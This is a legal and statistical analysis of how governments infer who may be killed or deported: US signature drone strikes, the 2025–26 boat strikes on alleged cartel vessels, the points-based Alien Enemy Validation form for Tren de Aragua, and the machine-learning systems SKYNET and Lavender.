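- "consorting" with known militants
- being one of a group of armed men travelling in trucks in an area under al-Qaeda's control

Better evidence would not make these signatures legally adequate, although the report of Heller's lecture attributes their failures to a lack of evidence. Camera footage might show that someone is a man of about twenty-five in a particular valley. He would then match the signature, but he could still be a schoolteacher. Heller's article finds that some signatures violate the principle of distinction "as a matter of law".

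The reasoning behind "consorting" is older than the 2008 policy. In November 2002, a CIA drone in Yemen destroyed a car carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, and five other men whom the agency had not identified. The Los Angeles Times explained that, under the customary rules, anyone sitting next to a legitimate target accepted the risk of death. Zenko notes that many legal scholars would disagree. One passenger turned out to be an American who had recruited six men for an al-Qaeda training camp, but under the ICRC's guidance even a recruiter remains a civilian. The government never presented evidence that the other four were involved in al-Harithi's plots. IHL might still have allowed the strike if the expected civilian harm was proportionate, but the CIA would have had to count unidentified passengers as civilians when it weighed that harm.

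The trucks are a harder case, since armed men travelling together do look like fighters. But ordinary people also live in places that al-Qaeda controls, and where most men own a rifle, wedding guests sharing a truck could fit the description. Officials also told reporters of a narrower signature, armed militants in trucks heading for the war in Afghanistan. The direction of travel is at least some evidence of what the men intend.

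### Applying both tests to a weapons delivery

Heller accepts transporting weapons as a signature, but whether the people doing it may be targeted still depends on the details. For example, a drone crew might see three men lift long, wrapped bundles into a pickup truck and drive away.

The test of legal adequacy assumes that the description is true and the bundles contain rockets. If the men are taking the rockets to fighters who are shelling an army post, they are directly participating in hostilities. If they are moving the rockets between depots, or smuggling them for a dealer who sells to anyone, they keep their protection under the ICRC's guidance, unless they also have a continuous combat function. "Transporting weapons" is therefore too broad. Something like "delivering weapons to an armed group for use in current fighting" would pass the test. If the men keep their protection, the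 crew might still lawfully destroy the truck, as in Melzer's example, but only if it weighed their deaths as civilian harm.

Evidentiary adequacy requires the crew to have good reason to believe that the bundles contain weapons, that the recipients belong to the armed group, and that the delivery is for current fighting. The shape of a bundle doesn't establish any of these things. The crew would have a much stronger case if it had followed the truck from a known arms store and an intercepted call had mentioned the delivery.

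Heller doubts that the United States usually had such evidence. Confirming that someone belongs to an armed group requires tracking over time, intercepted communications and human sources. But signature strikes mostly killed low- and middle-ranking militants, who were unlikely to be investigated that thoroughly. The most controversial strikes also took place in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where intercepts and informants were scarce.

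No international standard specifies how certain attackers must be. Kris, another of Shoker's interviewees, recalled that a crew had permission to strike if it was more than 45% sure that the people were not civilians, though Kris was unsure of the exact figure. If Kris remembered correctly, a crew could fire on people it thought were probably civilians. That would be hard to reconcile with the near-certainty standard in the White House's 2013 policy for strikes outside active war zones.

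### The military-age male

Heller called the use of "military-age male" (MAM) as a signature an unfortunate remnant of the Vietnam War. Colin Powell, who served there as an army officer and later became secretary of state, described the practice in his memoirs. If a helicopter crew saw a peasant who looked even slightly suspicious, a possible MAM, the pilot would fire in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took his movement as evidence of hostile intent and fired at him, even though the warning shots had provoked it. Powell admitted that this might have been brutal, but he also recalled that a sniper had killed a battalion commander who was observing MAMs from a helicopter.

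Military doctrine does not define the term, as Zenko points out, and the age range has varied widely. Before the 2004 assault on Fallujah in Iraq, American forces let women and children leave the city but not males aged 16 to 55. In unsecured areas of Afghanistan, soldiers could require biometric scans of all "fighting-age males", meaning those aged 15 to 70. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the range for drone targets as 20 to 40. Shoker generally uses 16 and over, but Kris learned from a commander that boys counted as men from about 12. A wide range does limited harm when it is used to select people for fingerprint scans, but much more when it is used to help select people to kill.

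Even an agreed age limit would have been hard to apply. Shoker's interviewees said they could tell men from women by their clothes and gait, and could often recognise men disguised as women. But age is almost impossible to judge on a drone's screen, and a combat function is not visible at all. Sex is the easiest part of the category to detect on camera, which probably helps explain why it mattered so much. Yet being male is a weak sign of being a fighter, even if every fighter is male. In a district with 10,000 men of military age, 200 of them fighters, the category would include every fighter, but 98 of every 100 men in it would not be fighters.

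Shoker's central argument is that analysts treated "military-age males" as a risk even though these men formally remained civilians. Analysts watched them more closely, and their presence made a strike easier to justify, especially since officials reportedly counted them as combatants after a strike unless intelligence cleared them.

The category also depended on assumptions about women. Some interviewees said that "women don't go outside", at least in rural areas, so crews tended to assume that anyone they saw outdoors was a man. They took homes as a sign of civilians. In the 2002 strike in Yemen, the women in al-Harithi's party were travelling in a separate car, and an American official said that the CIA would not have fired if they had been in his. A woman's presence could therefore prevent an attack when that of several unidentified men did not. The same assumptions would make it easy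 to overlook a woman who did fight.

The status of boys was less settled. Kris's commander had said that in "Middle Eastern culture" a boy became a man when he could no longer sit with the women and received a rifle. Taylor said that drone strikes had killed boys under 16, although official policy did not endorse this. Taylor also said that some colleagues described children's deaths as "cutting the grass before it grows". A few people's recollections cannot show how common such attitudes were.

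However, an official investigation into an American air strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, found similar confusion. The strike, in February 2010, killed between 15 and 23 civilians whom a Predator drone crew had been watching. When analysts reported that they might have seen children, the pilot said that if a child was assisting a military-age male, "that means he's guilty". One account given to investigators defined an adolescent as 7 to 13 years old, and another as 9 to 14. A sharper picture would not have resolved the disagreement over whether adolescents were a threat, because a major regarded them as children and therefore not hostile, while the main image analyst said that in war "they're considered dangerous".

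### The case for attacking conduct

None of this makes it wrong in principle to attack people whose names are unknown. Soldiers have always done so, and Issacharoff and Pildes (2013) point out in *Targeted Warfare* that the law of war traditionally defined enemies by the group they belonged to, not by what each had done. It would also be absurd to wait for the names of people who are about to attack one's own troops. A senior US military official used this argument in 2016, reserving the right to strike in response to "a force protection issue" as well as against individual terrorists (quoted in Choo, 2025, *Unmasking the 'Admixture' War Paradigm*).

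A signature strike's target may not belong to the enemy's forces. This is a better objection than Shoker's, which is that signature strikes punish people before they have done anything wrong. Shoker's objection would rule out much of ordinary warfare, since soldiers may lawfully attack a sleeping conscript who has never fired a shot, and the law does not regard his death as a punishment.

Knowing a target's name does not settle that question either. A personality strike can kill exactly the person on the list and still be unlawful if he had no combat role. Just Security discusses this problem in the context of Israel's killings of people it links to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It considers many of the killings almost certainly lawful, but says some may not be if press reports are accurate. A crew that watches a stranger assemble a car bomb has better grounds to attack than one that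 has found a named man but has no evidence of what he does now.

Officials also defended the quality of their evidence by citing "days" of drone surveillance, and one said in 2010 that the targets' actions over time had made it "obvious that they are a threat". A drone can watch for longer than a fighter jet, and its crew can wait for civilians to leave. Shoker accepts that drones generally kill fewer civilians than conventional air strikes, though she attributes this to their smaller warheads. But long surveillance can also reinforce a mistaken suspicion, because analysts may interpret everything the suspect does as confirmation.

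Heller cites an American official's 2011 claim that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. If this is true, the signatures helped to find militants. However, the claim does not include the number of other people the strikes killed, so it cannot be used to judge how precise they were.

The defence of signature strikes is strongest when those carrying out the strike have seen the target fighting or preparing a particular attack. It weakens the more they have to infer, as a comparison of seven reported signatures shows.

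| Reported signature | Is the conduct itself hostile? | What the attackers must still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling a car bomb | Yes | Whom the bomb is meant for |
| Transporting weapons | Yes, if they are for current fighting | The contents, the recipients and their plans |
| Exercising at a training camp | Partly | That an armed group runs the camp and the trainees will fight for it |
| Armed men driving towards the war in Afghanistan | Partly | That they intend to join the fighting |
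| Armed men in trucks in an al-Qaeda area | No | That they belong to al-Qaeda and have a combat role |
| Consorting with known militants | No | Why they are meeting, and whether the person has a combat role |
| Military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity | No | Any connection with an armed group |

Under the traditional rule, fighting members of an armed group are lawful targets even when they are doing nothing hostile, but the rule applies only once soldiers know who is in the group. In a signature strike, the signature has to establish membership, as a uniform does for an army. Living in a district or knowing a militant is not enough to establish it, though a defender might argue that the last three signatures are evidence of membership.

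Several weak signs can add up to a strong case, for instance if an armed man repeatedly travels from an al-Qaeda compound to places where attacks then occur. Those carrying out the strikes would have to specify which combinations of signs are sufficient and check how often those combinations are wrong. Adam Schiff, a senior member of the House intelligence committee whom Shoker cites, warned that insisting on stronger proof might end such strikes. If he was right, strikes on clearly hostile conduct were too rare to sustain the programme by themselves.

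## Inferring status from affiliation: boat strikes and gang-membership scores

In a signature strike, associating with militants was supposed to be evidence of a role in the fighting. Two American practices that began in 2025 treat a link to a listed group as enough. US forces have blown up boats because of a "connection" to a designated organisation. Immigration officers have used a points-based form to decide which Venezuelans belonged to the gang Tren de Aragua, so that the government could deport them without a hearing. The gang is also on the list used for the boat strikes, so an alleged member could face either a strike or deportation, depending on where the authorities found him.

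### From designation to strike

The government began by designating criminal groups as terrorist. The State Department has added 20 such groups to its public list of foreign terrorist organisations, according to *Killing Spree*, a 2026 report by Isacson and Walsh for the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group that wants the strikes to stop. Designation lets prosecutors charge people who support a group, but it does not by itself make anyone a military target.

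According to a Just Security timeline, President Trump reportedly signed a secret order in late July 2025 to use military force against Latin American groups that his administration had designated. The first strike, on 2 September, killed 11 people. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) defends the campaign in a legal opinion dated 5 September. That autumn, the Latin Times relayed an Associated Press report that Trump had declared that the cartels were "unlawful combatants" and that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with them. Officials have since said that the administration secretly declared the conflict weeks or months before the first strike.

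The opinion comes with a classified list of "designated terrorist organizations", or DTOs. The Intercept's *Trump Has a Secret List of 24 "Designated Terrorist Organizations"* (2025) names some of them: Tren de Aragua, the Colombian guerrillas of the Ejército de Liberación Nacional, several groups affiliated with the Sinaloa Cartel, and the Cártel de los Soles in Venezuela. CNN's sources, in a report carried by KION, said the list went beyond the groups the State Department had publicly designated. It is unclear how a group gets onto the list. A defence official quoted in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Conjures Up New "Terrorist" Designation to Justify Killing Civilians* called the term DTO "meaningless". Some experts doubt that the Cártel de los Soles is an organisation at all and describe it as a system of corruption, which would make it hard for anyone to prove that he is not connected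 to it.

The remaining step is to connect a boat to a listed group. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, attended a classified briefing on 30 October 2025 and described it in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing*. Pentagon officials told her that they needed only "a connection to a DTO or affiliate" to strike a boat and did not need to identify the people on board. If they found no connection, they would have the boat stopped and searched. Jacobs could not get a clear answer about what counted as a connection or how officials established one.

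The same officials said they could not detain or prosecute survivors of one attack because they did not have enough evidence. Jacobs said this led some people to speculate that the government needed stronger evidence to hold a man than to kill him. Another official suggested instead that a trial could expose informants and intercepts, and that prosecuting low-ranking smugglers was not worth that risk. This is plausible and would explain the lack of trials, but not why the Pentagon did not know who was on the boats.

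The intelligence may still reliably show what the boats carry. Six government officials told The Intercept they were highly confident that most or all of the boats had been smuggling drugs. The Associated Press investigated nine of the dead and found that they had been smuggling. One was a local crime boss and two were low-level criminals, but the others included labourers, a fisherman and a motorcycle taxi driver. Most of the nine were on their first or second trip. Evidence about a cargo is weak evidence of each person's relationship to a gang, yet a strike puts everyone on board in the same category. Isacson and Walsh add that "affiliate" could cover people several steps removed from a listed group, and think it likely that the dead include passengers, migrants or fishermen.

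By 1 December 2026 the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to CNN's *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) gives at least 248 deaths, although it appeared after a further strike on 5 December.

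### The administration's legal case

Few people outside the government have read the OLC opinion, but officials' statements and a related memorandum reveal much of the argument.

The administration's legal argument for the boat strikes starts from the claim that the cartels are "non-state armed groups" whose actions "constitute an armed attack" on the United States (quoted in the ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive*). An armed attack gives a state the right to defend itself, and the administration says the president can order that defence under his constitutional powers as commander in chief. On this view the resulting conflict is a war, so international humanitarian law (IHL) applies and soldiers may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. The orders to strike the boats would then be lawful, and a Justice Department spokesperson told The Intercept (2025)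 that personnel who carry them out are therefore "not subject to prosecution".

This leaves the crews, who mostly carry cargo. The OLC memorandum on the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 gives "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as an example of direct participation in hostilities. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* points out that the passage concerns the boat strikes. The reasoning is apparently that drugs sustain the cartels' war, so the people who ship them are taking part in it. If that were right, a smuggler could be a target without being a gang member.

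Secretary of State Marco Rubio also defended the strikes on practical grounds. He said in September 2025 that seizing boats "doesn't work" because the cartels expect to lose two percent of their cargo and include the loss in their costs. He said that blowing up the boats would stop the cartels.

The administration also maintains, according to Isacson and Walsh, that the campaign does not amount to "hostilities" under the statutes that require Congress to approve a war. This position requires counting a fisherman's transport of cocaine as participation in hostilities, but not the airstrike that kills him. That is not strictly contradictory, because the word has different meanings in those statutes and in the law of armed conflict.

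### The objection that there is no war

An armed conflict requires sustained fighting against a group organised enough to act as an armed force, so a president cannot create one by announcing it. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told The Intercept that al-Qaeda was at least capable of being in such a conflict, whereas no organised armed group is fighting the United States here. The New York Times, quoted in Goddard's *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump's Claims* (2025), reported that the opinion's premise of an armed conflict "derives heavily from assertions" by the White House.

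Without an armed conflict, nobody on the boats can be a combatant or a direct participant in hostilities, since those categories exist only in war. The crews are criminal suspects, and human rights law allows the authorities to kill them only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. Because there is no war, Isacson and Walsh conclude that the strikes are murder under American law rather than war crimes.

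Just Security goes further, arguing that the drugs, boats and crews would not be lawful targets even if IHL did apply. The ICRC's guidance supports this for the crews, since it protects even a driver who takes ammunition from a factory to a port. A man who carries cocaine is further still from any fighting, because others have to sell the drugs before the group can spend the money on weapons, which it might not do. The broader American test covers people who do a soldier's work for an armed group, but that does not normally include smuggling drugs for profit.

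These objections are much stronger than the administration's case as far as it is known. Drugs kill many Americans, but the test for an armed conflict concerns fighting, and the harm a trade causes cannot replace it. This dispute also has to be settled before the quality of the intelligence matters. If there is no armed conflict, nobody on these boats fits the construct "person who may lawfully be attacked", and the strikes would be unlawful even if the Pentagon knew every crew member's name and employer.

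### Eight points for membership

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 allows the president to detain and deport citizens of an enemy nation during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". In March 2025 Trump invoked it against Tren de Aragua, which he said was invading the United States. The Justice Department's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025), a memorandum from the attorney general dated 14 March, told officers whom to remove. It defined an "Alien Enemy" as a Venezuelan citizen aged fourteen or over who was not an American citizen or permanent resident and who was a member of the gang "as determined by reference to" an attached form.

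Officers can check age and nationality against documents, but Tren de Aragua does not publish a membership roll, so the form, called the Alien Enemy Validation Guide, both defines membership in practice and measures it. The form lists 20 items in six categories, worth 87 points in total.

| Category | Items and points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial outcomes and official documents | Conviction for gang-related activity (10); court records that identify the person as a member (5) | 15 |
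| Self-admission | Telling an officer, even unwittingly, for instance in an intercepted call (10) | 10 |
| Criminal conduct and information | Crimes with members (6); police or intelligence reports (4); credible witnesses or informants (3); detailed press reports (2); business with the gang (2) | 17 |
| Documents and communications | Calls with known members about gang business (10); messages to or about members (6); written rules or membership papers (6); suspicious payments (3) | 25 |
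| Symbolism | Gang tattoos (4); insignia or dress (4); social media posts (2); graffiti (2); hand signs (2) | 14 |
| Association | Frequently being seen with known members (2); group photos with two or more of them (2); living with them (2) | 6 |

A score of eight or more classifies someone as a gang member. At six or seven points, an officer may still "validate" him as one after consulting a supervisor and lawyers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Someone with five or fewer should not be validated "at this time", but according to a footnote, a low score is not a finding that he is not an Alien Enemy. No score can therefore establish that someone is not a member of the gang.

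In a hypothetical case, Luis, a 25-year-old Venezuelan, shares a flat in Dallas with two cousins whom the police have recorded as gang members. He has stars tattooed on his shoulders, and one cousin's phone contains a birthday photo of the three of them. The officer gives him 4 points for the tattoos, 2 for the photo and 2 for the flat, for a total of 8. Nothing in his file suggests that he has committed a crime or done anything for the gang.

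As a safeguard, the form requires the officer to consult a supervisor and ICE's lawyers before deciding a case in which every point comes from symbolism and association. They may still validate the person as a gang member, and a single point from any other category removes the requirement. Suppose Luis had no tattoos, but the police often saw him with his cousins (2 points) and he drove gang members to work for money, which an officer counted as providing a service to the gang (2 points). With the photo and the flat, he would again have 8 points. Under the instructions, the officer would then proceed to a warrant, though a supervisor would still have to approve it.

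Much of this total comes from Luis living with his cousins. People who share a flat are likely to be seen together and to appear in the same photos, so the association items are not independent evidence. They also depend on someone having classified the cousins correctly. The form does not define "known member" or prevent officers from using one man's eight points as evidence against his flatmates. No item subtracts points, so a clean record or a steady job cannot lower a score, although the supervisor may consider such facts.

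A written form has some merit. Gangs do use symbols, officers without a common rule might be even less consistent, and a conviction reasonably counts for more than a photograph. But the memorandum does not explain where the weights came from or how often people with eight points are not members.

Some of the government's own intelligence cast doubt on the items about appearance. In *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman*, Sarabia Roman (2025), a lawyer for the deportees, filed the form in court on 28 March with a 2023 notice from the Border Patrol's El Paso sector. The notice lists tattoos of stars, trains and AK-47 rifles as signs of "possibly being" a member or associate, but describes Chicago Bulls clothing and tattoos of clocks and roses as typical of Venezuelan culture and not a definite sign of membership. Yet The Independent reported that gang-associated dress included clothes with Michael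 Jordan logos, which could be worth 4 points, or could bring a man to 8 when combined with a tattoo.

### What courts and journalists found

On 15 March 2025 the government flew more than 200 Venezuelans to CECOT, a prison in El Salvador, 137 of them under the Act. Officers had to serve them with notice that they were not entitled to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review. Relatives of several men told reporters that the men had no connection to the gang. Asked about the selection, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Department of Homeland Security used "a litany of criteria", according to an NPR report carried by Aspen Public Radio (2025).

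In April the Supreme Court ruled that people facing removal under the Act must receive notice in time to challenge their removal through habeas corpus, a procedure for contesting detention before a judge. All nine justices agreed on that point. The attorney general amended the memorandum to allow such challenges but left the scoring unchanged.

In *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that the men already in El Salvador might be gang members, but wrote that "there is simply no way to know for sure", since none of them had been able to contest the accusation. He also cited significant evidence that many had no connection to the gang. The men later went to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange. In a February 2026 order, *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2026), Boasberg allowed them to contest their membership from abroad and told the government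 to pay for the return of those in third countries who wanted to come back for their cases. By March, lawyers had reached 91 of the deportees, and all but one wanted to proceed, according to Law360's *J.G.G. et al v. TRUMP et al*. Anyone who returned would go straight into American custody, though the deportees' wish to proceed does not prove that they were innocent.

On 2 September 2025, the day of the first boat strike, a panel of the federal appeals court for Texas rejected the premise behind the form, holding that Tren de Aragua's activities were not an invasion or predatory incursion. The full court set that ruling aside to rehear the case, then dismissed the case as moot in August 2026 because the government had deported the three plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law. The legal scholar Steve Vladeck regards this as a defeat for the administration in practice, since nobody is known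 to have been removed under the Act after 15 March 2025. The dismissal also means that no binding precedent forbids another attempt. None of these rulings settled whether eight points are good evidence of membership.

### Links, secrecy and ways out

| | Boat strikes | Validation form |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a link | An undefined "connection" to a listed group or an affiliate | Eight points from 20 listed items |
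| Whom officials classify | Everyone on a boat | One named person |
| What happens without a link | Interdiction and arrest | Ordinary immigration proceedings |
| Who may see the rule | Officials and some members of Congress | Anyone, since the court filing of March 2025 |
| How to leave the category | No known procedure | None at first; habeas corpus since April 2025 |

In both practices, a person's alleged link to a group determines which legal system they face. A smuggler without such a link gets the procedure the Coast Guard has used for decades, with orders to stop, warning shots and shots at the engine, followed by arrest and possibly a trial. A Venezuelan with a gang-membership score of five points should get an immigration case under ordinary law. People with an alleged link lose the procedures in which someone would normally test the evidence for it, so a mistake about the link is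 less likely to be discovered.

Once the gang-membership scoring form was public, lawyers could add up the points and compare the items with the Border Patrol's notice. Outsiders cannot check the boat strikes this way because the criteria are secret. US Southern Command, which runs the operation, told the Defense Department's inspector general that it could not publicly describe how it chooses between a strike and an interdiction. Jacobs also had the impression that the military gathered hardly any evidence after a strike. If so, even officials with full access could not calculate how often they were wrong.

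Leaving the category is difficult under either rule because a person's affiliation is partly what other people attribute to him. A fighter can give up his combat role, but a deckhand never had one to give up, and he may not know that his employer is on a secret list. IHL protects shipwrecked fighters who have stopped fighting, but after the first strike left two men clinging to wreckage, a commander ordered another strike that killed them. The United States reported recovering only three of the 28 people who initially survived attacks up to mid-July 2026. Luis could move out of the flat, but the photo and his tattoos would remain. The form's only time limit is that at least one scoring category must involve conduct or information from the past five years.

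Neither practice is known to depend on machine learning. An officer fills in the form by hand, and officials attribute the intelligence on the boats to informants and intercepted communications. Either rule could nevertheless be automated without changing its content. The form is already a simple algorithm:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Here each x is 1 if the item applies and 0 if it does not, each w is the number of points for that item, and the cut-off is S ≥ 8. A spreadsheet could do the sum, and image-recognition software could look for tattoos and faces in thousands of photographs. The software would process more people, but it would use the same definition of "member" as the paper form. Developers could also train a model on past cases to set the weights, but if officers had used the form to validate the people in those cases, the model would mostly reproduce the form's results.

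Automating the boat rule would require more decisions, because little of it is known to be written down. Software could trace calls and payments from a boat's owner to a listed group, then to that group's contacts, and then to their contacts. Someone would have to decide how many steps away a person can be and still count as an "affiliate".

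## Training a model to find militants: SKYNET and Lavender

Officials chose every weight in the gang-membership form. Developers can instead have a computer calculate the weights from past cases, a method called supervised learning. American intelligence analysts used this method in SKYNET, a programme that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers. According to six Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army used it in Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza, though the army disputes this.

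### How a classifier learns from labels

Suppose analysts want to find couriers among phone users. They describe each phone by a set of measurements, or features, such as how often it travels between cities and what share of its calls are incoming. They also give each phone in a training set a label, which is 1 for a courier and 0 for anyone else. A program tries out a scoring rule, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the rule to bring them closer together. It repeats this until the match stops improving. In symbols, it looks for the rule f that minimises

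Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the set of features of phone i, yᵢ is its label, and L is a penalty that grows with the gap between the score and the label. The developers test the finished rule on labelled phones kept out of training, then use it to score phones without labels.

Nothing in this formula refers to what a person really is, so the program can only reproduce whatever the labellers meant, including their mistakes. Suppose an army labels 1,000 people as "operatives" of a movement, of whom 800 are fighters and 200 are civil defence workers. The civil defence workers get a burst of calls after an explosion and then drive towards it. A rule that scored them low would incur 200 penalties, so training raises the score of anyone who behaves this way. The model will then flag rescue workers whom nobody had labelled, and perhaps reporters who hurry to the same places. Testing it on held-out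 cases will not expose the problem, because those labels follow the same definition.

Militants pose a further difficulty. An army may know some members of an armed group, but it rarely has a list of people it has confirmed as non-members. Developers can get around this by labelling everyone else 0. The model then learns to tell the people whom intelligence officers have already identified from the rest of the population. If all the positive labels are correct, then for a person with features x,

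P(labelled | x) = P(member | x) × P(labelled | member, x)

The last term is the chance that the army had already identified a member with those features. If it is the same for all members, the scores will be too low but will still rank people correctly. Usually it varies, because some members are easier to find than others. A member who phones his commander every day is easier to find than one who sends notes by hand, so the model will give high scores to people who resemble the first and overlook those who resemble the second.

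The damage also depends on how many members are wrongly included among the supposed non-members. If one phone in 100,000 belongs to a courier, a random sample of 100,000 phones will contain about one, which hardly matters. If 37,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were militants, a random sample of 100,000 people would contain about 1,600, and training would lower the scores of people like them.

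### SKYNET's seven couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a secret presentation dated June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked, describes an attempt to find people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts began with phones they already attributed to couriers and looked for others whose owners used them in similar ways. They scored every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left that country or Afghanistan, about 55 million in all. (Strictly, they counted "selectors", which are identifiers such as phone numbers, and one person may have several.)

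The analysts derived 80 features from metadata, meaning records of calls and locations without the content of conversations. A second presentation, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET*, lists behaviours of interest in the wider programme, such as receiving calls but never making any, often changing SIM cards or handsets, and frequently switching the phone off. People short of money or electricity might do the same.

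The analysts had seven positive examples, each a courier's phone number paired with a SIM identity, though some may have belonged to the same person. They drew 100,000 other phones at random as negative examples and assumed all of them were "nontargets". To test a method, they trained it on six of the couriers' phones and checked how high the seventh scored, repeating this until each of the seven had been left out once.

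Their first method averaged the couriers' features and ranked other phones by how close they were to that average. It did badly, so they turned to a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone spends more than three nights a month away from home. The trees differ because the program builds each one from a random part of the data. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

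The NSA reported each method's false alarm rate, which is the share of supposed nontargets that the method would flag. It measured this rate at the cut-off where the method missed half of the couriers. Applying those rates to 55 million phones gives the third column below.

| Method | False alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million phones | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
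| Random ranking | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 expected |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | Not given |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, extra labels | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

Even the lowest rate would produce thousands of false alarms. Al-Qaeda's leaders probably did not have thousands of couriers, so most of the flagged phones would belong to other people. However, the analysts looked at the 500 highest scores, and nothing in the slides indicates that they treated all 99,000 or 4,400 phones as suspect.

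The rates rest on very little evidence. A method tested on seven phones cannot miss exactly half, because three misses make 43% and four make 57%, so the 0.18% figure depends on how the model happened to score one or two phones. The couriers may also have shared habits because they served the same leaders. If so, each held-out phone was easier to find than the phone of a courier from another network would have been.

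The improvement to 0.008% came from a looser definition of a courier. The analysts searched one office's intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Such a report might contain the number of a courier's landlord or cousin as well as his own. Selecting by travel made the positive examples more alike in the behaviour that the model measured. It is unclear from the slides whether the second test still used only the original seven phones. If it included the new ones, the selection may account for some of the improvement. On another measure, which rewards ranking a held-out courier very near the top, the extra labels made the result slightly worse.

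Of the top 500 phones, 21 were already under surveillance, when chance would have produced fewer than one. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track". The model had clearly found more than noise, but this test measures agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, which were not all about couriers. The Intercept (2015) noted that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

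### Ahmad Zaidan's score

Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about him described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and in 2002 a man with a half-covered face had handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice. Such reporting would help explain why he travelled and used his phone much as al-Qaeda's messengers did. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) warned that treating this kind of work as evidence of terrorism could deter reporting in a country where journalists routinely interview the Taliban.

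Zaidan's slide carried a number from an American terrorism watch list, so officials had apparently classified him as a suspect before SKYNET scored him. They have not published their evidence. The analysts then presented his high score as an example of what the system could do. If the watch list was wrong about him, they mistook a false positive for a success. Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that it had put him on a list of people to kill.

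Patrick Ball, a statistician who was then director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the programme "bad science". Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports his objections that the NSA knew of too few terrorists to train and test a model, and that its test would be worthless if it had used the same records for both. The analysts held out each courier in turn, so the second objection applies at most to the random phones. The first is hard to answer, because success with a few phones from one network is weak evidence that the model could find couriers elsewhere.

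There is no public evidence that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about the programme, and outsiders do not know whether the agency refined or abandoned the method. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he could have meant using a phone to locate someone already targeted on other evidence. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that such analysis was one source among several. It still warns that a method based on associations and correlations could gradually displace the legal test, which depends on what a person does.

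A list with many errors can also be useful if analysts only use it to decide whom to watch. The CIA found bin Laden by tracking a courier, partly through calling patterns. Watching a few hundred innocent people invades their privacy, but analysts can stop once they realise the mistake.

### Lavender as the officers described it

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people, the Israeli army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). *‘Lavender’* also reports that the army had not routinely tracked junior members before the war and did not know who they were. The investigation, published with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call in April 2024, draws mainly on six unnamed intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI targeting in the war.

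The officers said Lavender learned the features of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

Lavender's features are secret, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of what such a system might use. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone every few months and changing address frequently. The war displaced almost everyone in Gaza, and one officer recalled that people were constantly changing phones, losing them or giving them to relatives. A model trained on peacetime records could therefore misclassify displaced civilians as militants.

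Someone who had worked with the data scientists behind Lavender was troubled by the labels. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. This also endangered civilians outside the training data, he said, because a model that learns from civilians' communication patterns is more likely to flag other civilians. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal scholar Emelie Andersin likewise argues that an overly broad category in the training data inevitably leads to systematic errors.

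The category also varied over time. A senior officer, identified as B., said that the number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined the term more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence staff, and B. thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them. On days without enough targets, the army lowered the cut-off. B. did not clearly distinguish these two changes, which have different effects. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70, for example, adds people who resemble the labelled cases less closely. If the army instead widened the definition used for the labels and retrained the model, a police officer could score 95, and raising the cut-off back to 80 would not protect him.

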